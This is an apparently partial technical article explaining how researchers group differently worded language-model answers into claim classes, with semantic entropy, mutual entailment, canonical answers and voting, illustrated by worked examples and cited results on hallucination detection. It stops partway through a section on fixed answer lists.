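# Grouping differently worded answers by the claim they assert

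## Why one belief appears as many different strings

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model usually picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The same question can therefore get different responses. Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital is Paris". A reader treats all three as the same answer, but they are separate strings, and the model assigns each its own probability.

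Researchers collect many responses to one question mainly for two reasons. Some want a better answer than a single response offers, so they choose the most common one. Others want to detect unreliable answers, since a model that gives many different cities or dates for the same factual question is probably guessing. Both uses require knowing how probable each answer is, and the probabilities of individual strings can be badly misleading about this.

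### Strings, claims and answer classes

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the question and the tokens already written. If x is the question and s is a response with tokens s₁, s₂ and so on, then

p(s | x) = p(s₁ | x) × p(s₂ | s₁, x) × p(s₃ | s₁, s₂, x) × …

A sentence usually means the same as many other sentences. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, contrast this with most machine learning, where outputs are mutually exclusive. For example, an image in class 17 is not also in class 29. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so any probability given to "It's Paris" is unavailable to "Paris". Each additional token also multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so long wordings each get little probability.

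A *sampled answer* is one random draw from the model's output distribution for a given question. Its *asserted claim* is the answer it gives, apart from wording, hedges and filler. This claim depends on the question, since "Paris" is a claim about France only as a reply to a question about France.

Two answers can also both be correct without asserting the same claim. *SePer* (Dai, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for measuring how much a retrieved document helps a model, lists "Peter", "Peter Bergmann" and "Ludwig Planck" as equally correct answers to a question about whom Einstein worked with in 1933, and would treat all three as a single event. "Peter" and "Peter Bergmann" can name the same man, but "Ludwig Planck" names someone else, so merging all three would hide that the model divides its probability between two people.

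To add up probability claim by claim, a researcher needs "asserts the same claim as" to be an equivalence relation. This means it must be reflexive (every response matches itself), symmetric (if a matches b, then b matches a) and transitive (if a matches b and b matches c, then a matches c). An equivalence relation puts every response in exactly one set, called an *answer class*. Transitivity can easily fail in practice. Suppose a rule matches two numerical answers whenever they differ by no more than 5. Then 10 matches 14 and 14 matches 18, but 10 does not match 18. The answer 14 could be grouped with either 10 or 18, and counting it in both classes would make the classes' probabilities add up to more than 1.

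Once the classes are in place, the probability of a claim c is the sum over all the strings in its class:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), for every string s in c

The sums for all the classes make up the *claim distribution*. Kuhn and colleagues write the formula with a placeholder for the relation, then fill it with a test of whether two responses imply each other. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a collapsing function defines the classes by assigning each pair of question and response to one of K categories. The addition is the same in both cases. Researchers estimate the shares from samples because a vocabulary of V tokens allows V to the power N strings of length N, which is too many to add up in full.

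Dai and colleagues call the distribution over answer classes the model's "belief distribution", and measure a document's usefulness by how much it raises the probability of the correct answer. Here, "belief" means only the claim distribution. This usage is provisional, and the evidence for and against it comes later.

### Entropy before and after merging

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

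H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm. It equals 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln K, when K outcomes are equally likely. The entropy of the claim distribution goes by the name *semantic entropy*. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the difference that merging makes with two imaginary sets of answers to the question about France:

| | First case | Second case |
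|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.5 | Paris | Paris |
| Probability 0.4 | Rome | It's Paris |
| Probability 0.1 | London | London |
| Entropy over strings | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Entropy over claims | 0.94 | 0.33 |

The three strings contribute 0.347, 0.367 and 0.230 to the entropy, for a total of 0.943 in both columns. In the first column, every string is a different claim, so merging leaves the entropy unchanged. In the second, "Paris" and "It's Paris" form one class with probability 0.9. That class contributes 0.095 and London still contributes 0.230, for a total of 0.325. A researcher who looked only at string entropy would rate the two cases as equally uncertain, although in the first the model gives Rome almost as much probability as Paris.

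The missing 0.618 is the entropy of the choice between two wordings (0.687), weighted by the 0.9 probability that one of them occurs. String entropy is always the sum of a part for the claims and a part for the wordings within each claim. Merging can therefore lower entropy but never raise it, so a rule that merges answers asserting different claims will make a model look more certain than it is.

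### When merging changes the leading answer

Paris was ahead in the second column both before and after merging, but merging can change which answer leads. If "Rome" has probability 0.4, "Paris" 0.35 and "It's Paris" 0.25, then "Rome" is the most likely string, but Paris is the most likely claim, with a total probability of 0.6.

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests and gave it that name. A common way to test a model was to compute the probability of each option as a string and take the highest. One question in the paper asks what a man should use to submerge himself in water, with "whirlpool bath", "puddle", "cup" and "coffee cup" as options. Only the first makes sense, but a model can put much of its probability on "bathtub", a good answer that isn't listed, and leave very little for the rarer phrase "whirlpool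 bath". Another question asks for the most populous nation in North America. GPT-3 (a model that OpenAI released in 2020) gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but gives "U.S. of A." a lower one.

One remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral prompt such as "the answer is", so that the option is no longer penalized for being a rare phrase. This method does not add up the probabilities of synonyms. Its score was the best or joint best on 62.5% to 87% of 16 test sets, depending on the size of the model.

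The evidence that competition between wordings explains the gain is more mixed. Holtzman and colleagues reversed a test of causes and effects, so that the model scored one fixed sentence after different contexts and no two wordings could compete. If competition explains the gain, plain string probability should be more accurate on the reversed test. Accuracy rose from 69.0% to 73.0% for a model with 1.6 billion parameters, but it stayed at 68.4% for one with 2.7 billion and fell from 85.2% to 83.6% for the largest, with 175 billion. The reversed sentences are probably less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

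Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) quantified the idea in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. For each option, they subtract the probability of the listed wording from the total probability of that wording and all its synonyms, then add up the differences across options. They note that this sum usually cannot be computed because the full list of synonyms is rarely known. But it cannot exceed the total probability of answers outside the listed options, which is easy to compute.

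Merging synonyms cannot change the choice when the top string outweighs all the others combined. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, the other strings share 0.10. Even if they were all synonyms of "puddle", that claim would reach only 0.45 and still lose. If the top two strings had 0.45 and 0.40 instead, the remaining 0.15 could lift the second above the first.

When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options in the prompt and added two worked examples, surface form competition could have affected at most 5% of the predictions of models trained to follow instructions. Accuracy did not always rise with the probability on the listed options. Two models without that training, OPT 30B and the GPT-3 version curie, were most accurate with the prompt that put the least probability on those options. Surface form competition is real, but it does not explain every error in these tests,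 and a suitable prompt can nearly eliminate it. An open question has no list of options to put in the prompt, so the differently worded answers have to be merged afterwards.

### Comparison and summary

Methods that work from several sampled answers have two separate steps. First, a *comparison rule* determines whether, or how far, two responses give the same answer. Then a summary turns those results into a score or a choice. Common summaries are the entropy of the claim distribution, the share of answers in the largest class, and a majority vote, which returns that class's claim as the final answer.

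*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) samples about 40 responses to each question, from one model or several, and groups the ones that match. Two responses match if they select the same option on a multiple-choice question, or if their final answers to a mathematical problem are mathematically equal, whatever the reasoning before them. A vote over the groups determines the answer, and the entropy over the same groups is used to estimate how far to trust it.

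The summaries keep different amounts of information. A model that divides its probability equally between two claims has a top share of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. One that gives 0.5 to a single claim and 0.1 to each of five others has the same top share but an entropy of 1.50. A mistake in comparing answers affects all of the summaries, so a better summary cannot fix it. If a rule fails to merge "Paris" with "It's Paris" in the example where "Rome" has 0.4, Rome wins the vote, the top share is 0.4 instead of 0.6, and the entropy is 1.08 instead of 0.67.

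### From exact match to voting

Researchers in question answering met this problem when they had to mark a model's answer against a reference answer. The simplest rule is exact match. In *SQuAD* (2016), a reading test with more than 100,000 questions, an answer counts as correct if it is identical to one of the reference answers, ignoring punctuation and articles. Under this rule, one person's answers scored only 77.0% when marked against other people's. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough", and few came from real disagreement.

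Alias lists relax the rule. In *TriviaQA*, a collection of questions by trivia enthusiasts, Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017) accept any alternative name that Wikipedia records for the reference answer. This suits their material because about 93% of the answers they inspected were titles of Wikipedia articles. The lists are still incomplete, since 3 of the 100 supposed errors they checked by hand were valid answers missing from the key. Another 12 were partly correct, such as "Napoleonic" for "Napoleonic Wars".

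Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber (2021), in *What's in a Name?*, measured how adding aliases to the reference answers affects scores. In one of their examples, a question about the chief executive of Apple had "Timothy Donald Cook" as its only reference answer, so exact match marked "Tim Cook" wrong. Adding aliases raised scores by 4.8 percentage points on TriviaQA, 1.5 on Natural Questions (a set of real search queries) and 0.7 on SQuAD. The researchers then examined 50 answers from each set that had changed from wrong to right, and judged 145 of the 150 changes valid.

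Bad aliases in the training data show how a list of alternative names can fail. One entry listed "France" as another name for Paris. Another listed "Everton F.C." as another name for "the people's club", which doesn't help when the question asks for the club's nickname. Two names for the same thing can be different answers if the question is about the name.

*CHORD* (2026), on detecting false answers, still uses TriviaQA's alias lists because a correct answer may not match the standard form. Other researchers use a language model to compare answers. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) prompts one to judge whether the predicted and reference answers name the same entity, allowing aliases and abbreviations. Such grading needs only one class, for correct answers, but a claim distribution must also group wrong answers that make the same claim, such as "Rome" and "It's Rome". An answer key doesn't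 list the variants of wrong answers.

Voting over final answers groups wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), Wang, Wei and colleagues had models write out their reasoning before answering, and sampled 40 responses per question. For arithmetic problems, they discarded the reasoning, took the first number after the words "The answer is", and returned the most common number. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

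Responses were also weighted by their probability instead of each being counted once. Accuracy was 59.9% with the raw probability of the whole string and 74.1% with an adjustment for length, which was about the same as the plain count. One likely reason raw probabilities did worse is that likely strings already turn up more often among the samples, so the weights favour them a second time.

Comparing answers is almost trivial in this method, because two answers of 18 are simply the same number. Wang and colleagues therefore limited it to problems whose answers come from a fixed set. They added that it could extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two responses agree or contradict each other. Kuhn and colleagues published one such measure the following year, which tests whether two responses imply each other.

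## Same answer if each implies the other

One statement *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Under *mutual entailment*, two responses count as the same answer when each, read together with the question, entails the other. Suppose the question is where two countries signed a treaty. "In Paris" entails "in France", but not the reverse, so these are different answers. "In Paris" and "in the French capital" entail each other, so they are the same answer.

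The strongest argument for this rule is that it needs very little preparation. It requires no list of possible answers, no examples marked right or wrong, and no domain knowledge beyond what it takes to read the two responses. Unlike an answer key, it also groups wrong answers.

The rule is also an equivalence relation, which is what sorting answers into classes requires. Every statement entails itself, and the order of two statements doesn't affect whether they entail each other. If a and b entail each other, and b and c do too, then a and c entail each other through b. A perfect judge of entailment would therefore put every response in exactly one class.

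Similarity measures offer no such guarantee. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study of the range of claims that models make, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) found a similarity of 0.94 out of 1 between "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" and its negation.

### The algorithm

The procedure that Kuhn and colleagues introduced has six steps:

1. Sample several responses to the question. Most of their experiments used ten.
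2. Put the first response in a class of its own.
3. Take the next response and the first member of an existing class, and attach the question to both.
4. Run an entailment classifier on the pair in both directions.
5. If both results are "entailment", add the response to that class. Otherwise try the next class, and open a new one if none matches.
6. When every response has a class, add up the probabilities in each class and compute the entropy.

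The third step is needed because "Paris" is a claim about France only as a reply to the question. The classifier was DeBERTa-large, a language model further trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The algorithm could use any classifier of this type.

Suppose the responses are, in order, "Paris", "It's Paris", "Rome", "The capital is Paris" and "London". "Paris" starts the first class, and "It's Paris" joins it. "Rome" doesn't match "Paris", so it starts a second class. "The capital is Paris" joins the first class after one comparison, and "London" starts a third class because it matches neither "Paris" nor "Rome". This takes five comparisons, whereas comparing every pair would take ten. If each response counts equally, the classes have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.95.

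Ten responses make 45 pairs, and each pair needs two runs of the classifier. The actual number of runs is usually far lower than 90 because the responses fall into few classes. Kuhn and colleagues counted the classes for Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model. On TriviaQA, ten responses formed an average of 1.89 classes when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage, the averages were 1.27 and 1.77.

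The number of classes is therefore a rough warning that an answer may be wrong. The usual measure of such a warning is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The number of classes alone reached 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.66 on CoQA, compared with 0.83 and 0.77 for semantic entropy.

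### Checking the matches by hand

Kuhn and colleagues tested the comparison rule itself by hand-labelling 300 generated answers from each dataset for whether they meant the same thing. The algorithm agreed with these labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA (95.3% in the paper's appendix).

These figures are encouraging, but a single accuracy score doesn't separate the mistake of merging answers that differ from that of splitting answers that agree. It also depends on how many pairs really match. Ten responses to a CoQA question rarely formed more than two classes, so a rule that always reported a match might also have scored well.

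The classifier's accuracy also depends on how coherent the responses are. Temperature controls how randomly each token is chosen, and the method detected wrong answers best at a temperature of 0.5. At 1.5, many responses to CoQA questions were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Kuhn and colleagues inspected 100 of the classifier's decisions at this setting and found only 61% correct.

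*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) compares complete groupings from two methods with those of a human rater. One method uses a language model to judge mutual entailment, and the other clusters embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The mutual entailment groupings matched the human rater's more closely on four of six scores and less closely on two, so the method's practical advantage over similarity was modest.

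### Why the order of comparison can matter

Comparing a new response with only one member of each class is enough if the relation is transitive. Suppose a class contains r and t, and the new response s matches r. Since r matches t, s must match t as well. If s does not match r, it cannot match t either, because t matches r and s would then have to match r too.

A real classifier makes mistakes and tolerates small differences, so its decisions may not be transitive. Imagine three answers to the question of when a band broke up: A is "in the late 1960s", B is "around 1970" and C is "in the early 1970s". A lenient classifier could match A with B and B with C, but deny that A matches C. The classes then depend on which answer comes first:

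| First answer | Classes | Largest share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A and B; C | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| B | A, B and C | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | B and C; A | 0.67 | 0.64 |

If B comes first, A and C both match it and there is one class. If A comes first, B joins its class, but the algorithm then compares C only with A and opens a second class. The three answers and the classifier's decisions about them are the same in every row, so whether the entropy is 0 or 0.64 depends only on the order of the random samples, which is arbitrary.

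Kuhn and colleagues acknowledged that the classes might depend on the order of comparison. They reported no noticeable problem in practice, because the matches they inspected were usually clear-cut. Reshuffling the same responses and counting how often the classes change would give stronger evidence.

A common remedy is to compare every pair of responses, link those that match, and treat all responses linked directly or through others as one class, called a *connected component*. A, B and C then form one class whatever order they come in. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025), which is about making models' outputs more varied, uses this method because a language model's judgments of similarity may not be transitive. *HEDGE* (2025), which is about false answers to questions about images, merges responses in a similar way and filters out contradictions so that opposites do not end up together.

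Connected components make the result repeatable, but one false match can distort the entropy much more than in the original algorithm. Suppose five responses are versions of "Paris" and five are versions of "Rome". The correct entropy is 0.69. There are 25 pairs with one response from each group, and a single false match among them merges all ten responses and lowers the entropy to 0. If 2% of such pairs matched by mistake, independently of each other, this would happen to 40% of questions like this one. In the original algorithm, one false match would typically move a single response into the wrong class, leaving an entropy of 0.67.

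The danger is greater when the classes are used to train a model. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, trained models to search for documents before answering. They linked two responses when the classifier's entailment probability exceeded a threshold in both directions, and treated each connected component as a class. Part of the reward was the increase in the log probability of the correct class after the model read the documents. They chose this over a fall in entropy because a model can also reduce its entropy by becoming confident in a wrong answer. If a false link merged wrong answers into the correct class, the model would still be rewarded for them.

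With this reward, a 3-billion-parameter model averaged between 30.4% and 34.6% accuracy on seven question sets, depending on the reward's weight, compared with 29.9% without the reward. The improvement did not grow steadily with the weight, but the classes were evidently good enough to provide a useful signal.

Spectral clustering is less sensitive to a single bad link because it uses the overall pattern of matches. Two groups with many internal links and only one between them can stay separate. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) relies on this to remove errors in a language model's pairwise judgments. The method requires a way to choose the number of groups.

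*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) still uses the original procedure in its implementation of semantic entropy, comparing each new response with the existing classes. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of ways to measure uncertainty, puts semantic entropy among the methods with the strongest assumption about matches, which is that they are yes-or-no, symmetric and transitive. Mutual entailment satisfies that assumption in logic, but a classifier only approximates it.

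### Detecting wrong answers in 2024

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the approach on a larger scale to detect *confabulations*, which are wrong answers that change arbitrarily when the model answers again. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes gave the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time has low semantic entropy, so this method cannot detect the mistake.

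The researchers took 400 test questions from each of five datasets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real search queries) and SVAMP (elementary-school mathematics). They withheld the passages that come with some questions, because models that could read them made too few mistakes to study. Six models answered in full sentences: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion.

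Farquhar and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from each model at a temperature of 1 and used them to compute the entropy. They sampled one more at 0.1, which GPT-4 marked against the reference answer. To judge entailment, they replaced DeBERTa with GPT-3.5, whose decisions agreed well with those of human raters.

They computed each class's share in two ways. The standard version adds up the probabilities of the class's responses, adjusted for length, and rescales the totals to sum to 1. The *discrete* version only counts responses, so a class with six of the ten has a share of 0.6. This version works even when a model's token probabilities are unavailable, as GPT-4's were at the time.

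The table gives the average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and dataset:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| String entropy | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 |

P(True) is the probability that the model replies "true" when it is shown its own sampled answers and asked whether a proposed answer is true. The prompt included up to 20 worked examples. Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether its answer will be correct. It needs labelled questions, and its performance fell when the training questions came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy needs no training and had an average AUROC between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes.

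The comparison with string entropy is the most informative because both methods start from the same kind of sampled responses. Merging responses that mean the same thing raised AUROC by about 0.10. The discrete version performed about as well as the standard one, so most of the improvement seems to come from the grouping and little from the exact token probabilities.

At an AUROC of 0.790, a right answer looks more uncertain than a wrong one in about a fifth of pairs containing one of each. Some of those wrong answers are consistent mistakes, which the method is not meant to detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the figure as a lower bound on how well it detects confabulations. P(True) improved with model size, and they expected it to become more competitive for very capable models. All six models date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for newer ones.

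The algorithm also made grouping mistakes in both directions. It separated a full date from the year alone when the difference probably didn't matter, and it merged "brain" with "central nervous system" in answers about which part of the body encephalitis inflames. The second example comes from *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post by OATML, the Oxford research group that developed the method. The group strongly recommends inspecting real examples before relying on the method.

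According to OATML, the whole procedure needs roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer. The group fixed bugs that had made the 2023 results much worse than they should have been, and changed the formula for estimating entropy, so the results from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### From single answers to long passages

Mutual entailment works poorly on whole passages. Two biographies of the same person almost never entail each other, since each contains details that the other omits. Ten biographies could form ten classes even if none contradicts another. Regenerating one sentence at a time does not solve this, because one version may continue with the person's family and another with their profession.

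Farquhar and colleagues therefore converted each passage into a set of short questions:

1. A language model splits the passage into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a model writes six questions that the claim could answer, without giving the answer away.
3. The original model answers each question three more times, in as few words as possible.
4. The algorithm groups these three answers together with the original claim and computes their semantic entropy.
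5. The average over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Suppose a biography says someone was born in 1931. A question asks when the person was born, and the new answers are 1931, 1931 and 1928. Including the original claim, the classes have shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. Four different answers would give the maximum of 1.39.

To test the procedure, the researchers had GPT-4 write short biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other detailed coverage. The biographies contained 150 factual claims, of which the researchers judged 45 to be wrong. The test used 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 in total. If more than half of the answers to a question were refusals such as "unknown", the researchers assigned that question the maximum uncertainty.

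DeBERTa was the judge again, but it missed some genuine matches, so the entailment rule was looser than for single answers. Two answers matched if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This rule is not transitive even with a perfect judge. For example, "a pianist" and "a violinist" both entail "a musician", so each matches it, but they do not match each other because neither entails the other. The three answers therefore form one class if "a musician" comes first and two if "a pianist" comes first.

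Semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true or using a version of P(True) adapted to passages. The researchers also discarded the most suspicious claims and measured the accuracy of the rest. Semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy until they had discarded 20% of the claims, when P(True) became slightly better.

The result supports splitting passages into claims, but 45 mistakes by one model are a small sample for comparing methods, especially since claims about the same person are not independent. Farquhar and colleagues identified question writing as the main source of errors.

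### Choosing the size of a claim

Later studies tested this weak point more thoroughly. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, compared several methods on 500 requests for biographies and 400 requests for facts about science and geography. Five models wrote an original response and ten further samples for each request, and a language model marked every claim against Wikipedia. These are the ranges of AUROC across the five models, using the best version of each method:

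| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Check each claim against the other full responses | 0.724–0.794 | 0.669–0.718 |
| Link claims and responses in a graph | 0.727–0.800 | 0.664–0.716 |
| Write a question for each claim and compare new answers | 0.618–0.654 | 0.555–0.590 |

The first method uses entailment in only one direction. It computes the probability that each of the ten other responses entails the claim, then takes the average. This suits long passages, because a response can support a claim while also saying many other things. The second method links each claim to every response that entails it, then measures how central the claim is in that network. It requires splitting every response into claims, but was rarely much better than the first.

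The questions did poorly largely because each claim contained too little information. One claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. If the question is what her profession was, the answers may vary even when the model knows the facts, because "comedian" and "writer" are also correct. Asking whether she was an actor gives away the answer. A question based on a full sentence listing all her professions is better, because only the complete list is correct.

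This is weaker evidence against the 2024 procedure than it appears from the table. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and six questions per claim, while Bouchard and colleagues used very small claims and one question per claim. Larger claims have their own drawback, because one part can be true and another false. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) adds a second round of splitting because the first often leaves several claims in one sentence. The second round avoids mixing true and false parts, but makes it harder to write a question with only one correct answer.

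Checking claims against full responses avoids the questions, but it does not produce a claim distribution. Suppose four of ten responses support 1931 as a birth year. The score would be about 0.4 whether the other six give 1928 or leave out the date. Bouchard and colleagues also tried a version that ignores neutral results and compares only entailment with contradiction. It was less accurate in all ten combinations of model and dataset. A claim's absence from the model's other responses therefore seems to be useful evidence that the claim is wrong, even though it does not show what the model would answer instead.

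### Grouping claims from many passages

Another approach is to pool the claims from many passages and group them directly, as Wright and colleagues did with 70 million claims from 27 models on 155 topics. They could not compare every pair, so they compared each claim only with the most similar earlier ones. A new claim joined the class of its best match if the two entailed each other. Because a claim needs to match only one member of a class, chains like the one from A to C can form. They split classes of more than 100 members by clustering the claims by similarity.

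A language model then judged samples of the results. It rated the classes 4.17 out of 5 for how well their claims belonged together, and judged that 13.8% of the ungrouped claims it checked should have been in a class. Clustering by similarity alone scored 3.48 but left out only 0.4%. Entailment therefore produced more coherent classes but left more matching claims ungrouped, and these missed matches make models' claims look more diverse than they are.

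The quality rating is a lenient test, however. A class received the top mark if all its sentences shared at least one piece of information, which is much less than mutual entailment requires. Two sentences about Shannon's work could share a fact and still make different claims, so the rating may miss many false merges.

Pooled claims can also serve as a record of what a model knows. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) sampled eight long responses to each question and kept the claims that Wikipedia supported. They removed duplicates and unimportant claims, then used the rest as a checklist to reward a model for covering those facts. This requires recognizing repeated claims, but not measuring the share of responses that contain each one.

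The shares in a pool of claims also mean something different from the shares in a claim distribution. "Born in 1931" and "born in 1928" are competing answers to one question, so a higher probability for one leaves less for the other. "Born in 1931" and "worked as a chemist" can both be true, and a model may mention the second more often just because it is more relevant to the prompt. Only claims that answer the same question show how a model divides its probability between alternatives.

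## Same answer if both reduce to one canonical answer

Mutual entailment compares responses with one another and sorts them into unnamed classes. Another approach reduces each response to a short standard form, its *canonical answer*, and counts two responses as the same answer if these forms are identical. "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" both become "paris", so they match without the responses being compared directly.

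The collapsing function assigns each response a class. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, write it as B(x, z), where x is the question and z is the response.

Such a function produces an equivalence relation because two responses match when B has the same value for both, and equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive. This holds even when B puts some responses in the wrong class. Each such mistake moves only one response, whereas one false link can merge two connected components.

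The classes need not reflect meaning. A function that sorted responses by first letter would also put each one in exactly one class. Nakkiran and colleagues define their framework for any grouping function B and point out that a model's shares may match its accuracy under one choice of B but not under another.

### Why names are useful

Names matter most when a researcher compares distributions. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, measure how much of a model's uncertainty comes from ambiguous phrases in the question. One of their examples is a question about the height of the tallest building in "the city", with no city named. Their method generates several clarified versions of the question, samples answers to each, and calculates how much the clarifications reduce the entropy.

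Suppose an ambiguous question has two equally likely clarifications, and the model never varies its answer to either one, so both entropies are 0. If both clarifications get the same answer, the ambiguity made no difference. If they get different answers, the combined distribution has an entropy of 0.69, all of it due to the ambiguity. Grouping the answers to each clarification separately would produce one unnamed class per clarification in both cases, so a researcher couldn't tell the cases apart. Lee and colleagues therefore pool the answers to all the clarifications and group them once. With canonical answers, a researcher could add another clarification or another model later without regrouping everything.

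A canonical answer can also be the input to another step. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives a language model an ambiguous question and one possible answer, and has it write a clearer question to which only that answer is correct. To test whether a model could predict its own claim distribution before it began to answer, Nakkiran and colleagues trained a small add-on to the model on 50 canonical answers per question. Ordinary training worked because the canonical answers were short texts.

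Some methods group answers first and then choose a label for each group. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) groups responses by the similarity of their embeddings, then labels each group with its most frequent response. These labels are readable, but they may differ between runs, with one run choosing "Paris" and another "It's Paris".

Extraction can also take less computation. Fifty responses form 1,225 pairs, while a collapsing function needs only 50 calls. The saving is smaller in practice because the entailment algorithm doesn't compare every pair. If the 50 responses fall into ten equal classes, it needs 265 comparisons, or 530 runs of the classifier. If all 50 agree, it needs 49 comparisons, or 98 runs. Each call to a large language model also takes more computation than a run of a small classifier.

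### Extraction in two stages

Nakkiran and colleagues had models answer in a short phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after written reasoning. The full-sentence prompt gave example answers with deliberately varied structures, which encouraged the models to word the same answer in different ways. They sampled 50 responses to each question and collapsed them in two stages.

The first stage produces the canonical answer. For short phrases and written reasoning, a simple program picks out the final answer. For full sentences, the language model Qwen3-14B-Instruct receives the question and the response, and returns only the core answer. Its prompt includes these rules:

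| Type of answer | Example | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviation | USA | United States of America |
| Number in words | eight | 8 |
| Place with its region | Seattle, Washington | Seattle |
| Full date | August 1, 1990 | 1990-08-01 |
| Partial date | July, 2000 | July, 2000 |

The program then converts everything to lower case and strips spaces.

In the second stage, the same language model judges whether two responses agree on the answer, and the program groups those that do. This stage matches answers that still differ in wording after the first, such as "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle". Nakkiran and colleagues skip it for mathematics, where the first stage already produces a number or symbol that a program can compare.

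The second stage weakens two advantages of a collapsing function. In theory, B depends only on the question and one response, but in this implementation the class of a non-mathematical answer also depends on the judge's comparisons with other answers, so intransitive decisions can again cause problems. The second stage also requires more calls. If 50 responses reduce to ten different short forms, comparing every pair adds 45 calls to the original 50. For open questions, the method is a hybrid in which extraction removes most differences in wording and a pairwise judge handles the rest.

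Fixed rules can also discard information that distinguishes one answer from another. Keeping only the most precise part of a place name turns both "Portland, Oregon" and "Portland, Maine" into "Portland". These are different answers to a question about where someone was born, but a judge given only the short forms cannot tell them apart. This mistake affects every response of the same form, so taking more samples does not reduce it.

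### Grouping by entity or fact

A language model can also group a whole list of answers in one call. Lee and colleagues prompt the model to group answers only if they refer to the same real-world entity or fact. Under this rule, "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" are the same answer to a question about who wrote a novel, although the names share no words. The model can apply the rule here only if it has learned that both names refer to the same person. Like an alias list, the rule fails if the question is about the name itself.

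Many answers are not entities, so other prompts define what counts as the same answer for a particular subject. *Calibrated?* (2026) examines how mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect models' answers to medical questions. Under its prompt, answers are the same if they give the same diagnosis, treatment, mechanism or management plan, even if one is more detailed. Under the stricter prompt in *What Is a Clarification?*, answers that differ in date, number or specificity are different.

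Even a detailed rule can be inconsistent. The medical prompt says to group answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Ibuprofen and naproxen are different drugs in the same class, so both instructions apply when one answer recommends ibuprofen and another recommends naproxen. The grouping model can follow only one of them, and it may not follow the same one each time.

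*Calibrated?* used GPT-5-mini to group the answers and checked 50 of the resulting classes by hand to confirm that the answers in each were similar. This check can find answers that the model wrongly merged, but not matching answers that it put in separate classes, because the inspector looks at only one class at a time.

### Lists fixed in advance

If the possible answers are known beforehand, B can assign each response to an entry on a list. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) does this with questions from the American game show *Family Feud*, which come with answers from 100 people. When the show asked for something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The aim is to train a model to give answers in similar proportions, which requires comparing the distribution of its answers with that of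 the human ones.

Jo tried two ways of using the lists:

- **Scoring listed answers.** This method calculates the probability of each listed answer as an exact string and ignores everything else. "Periodicals" would add nothing to the share for magazines.
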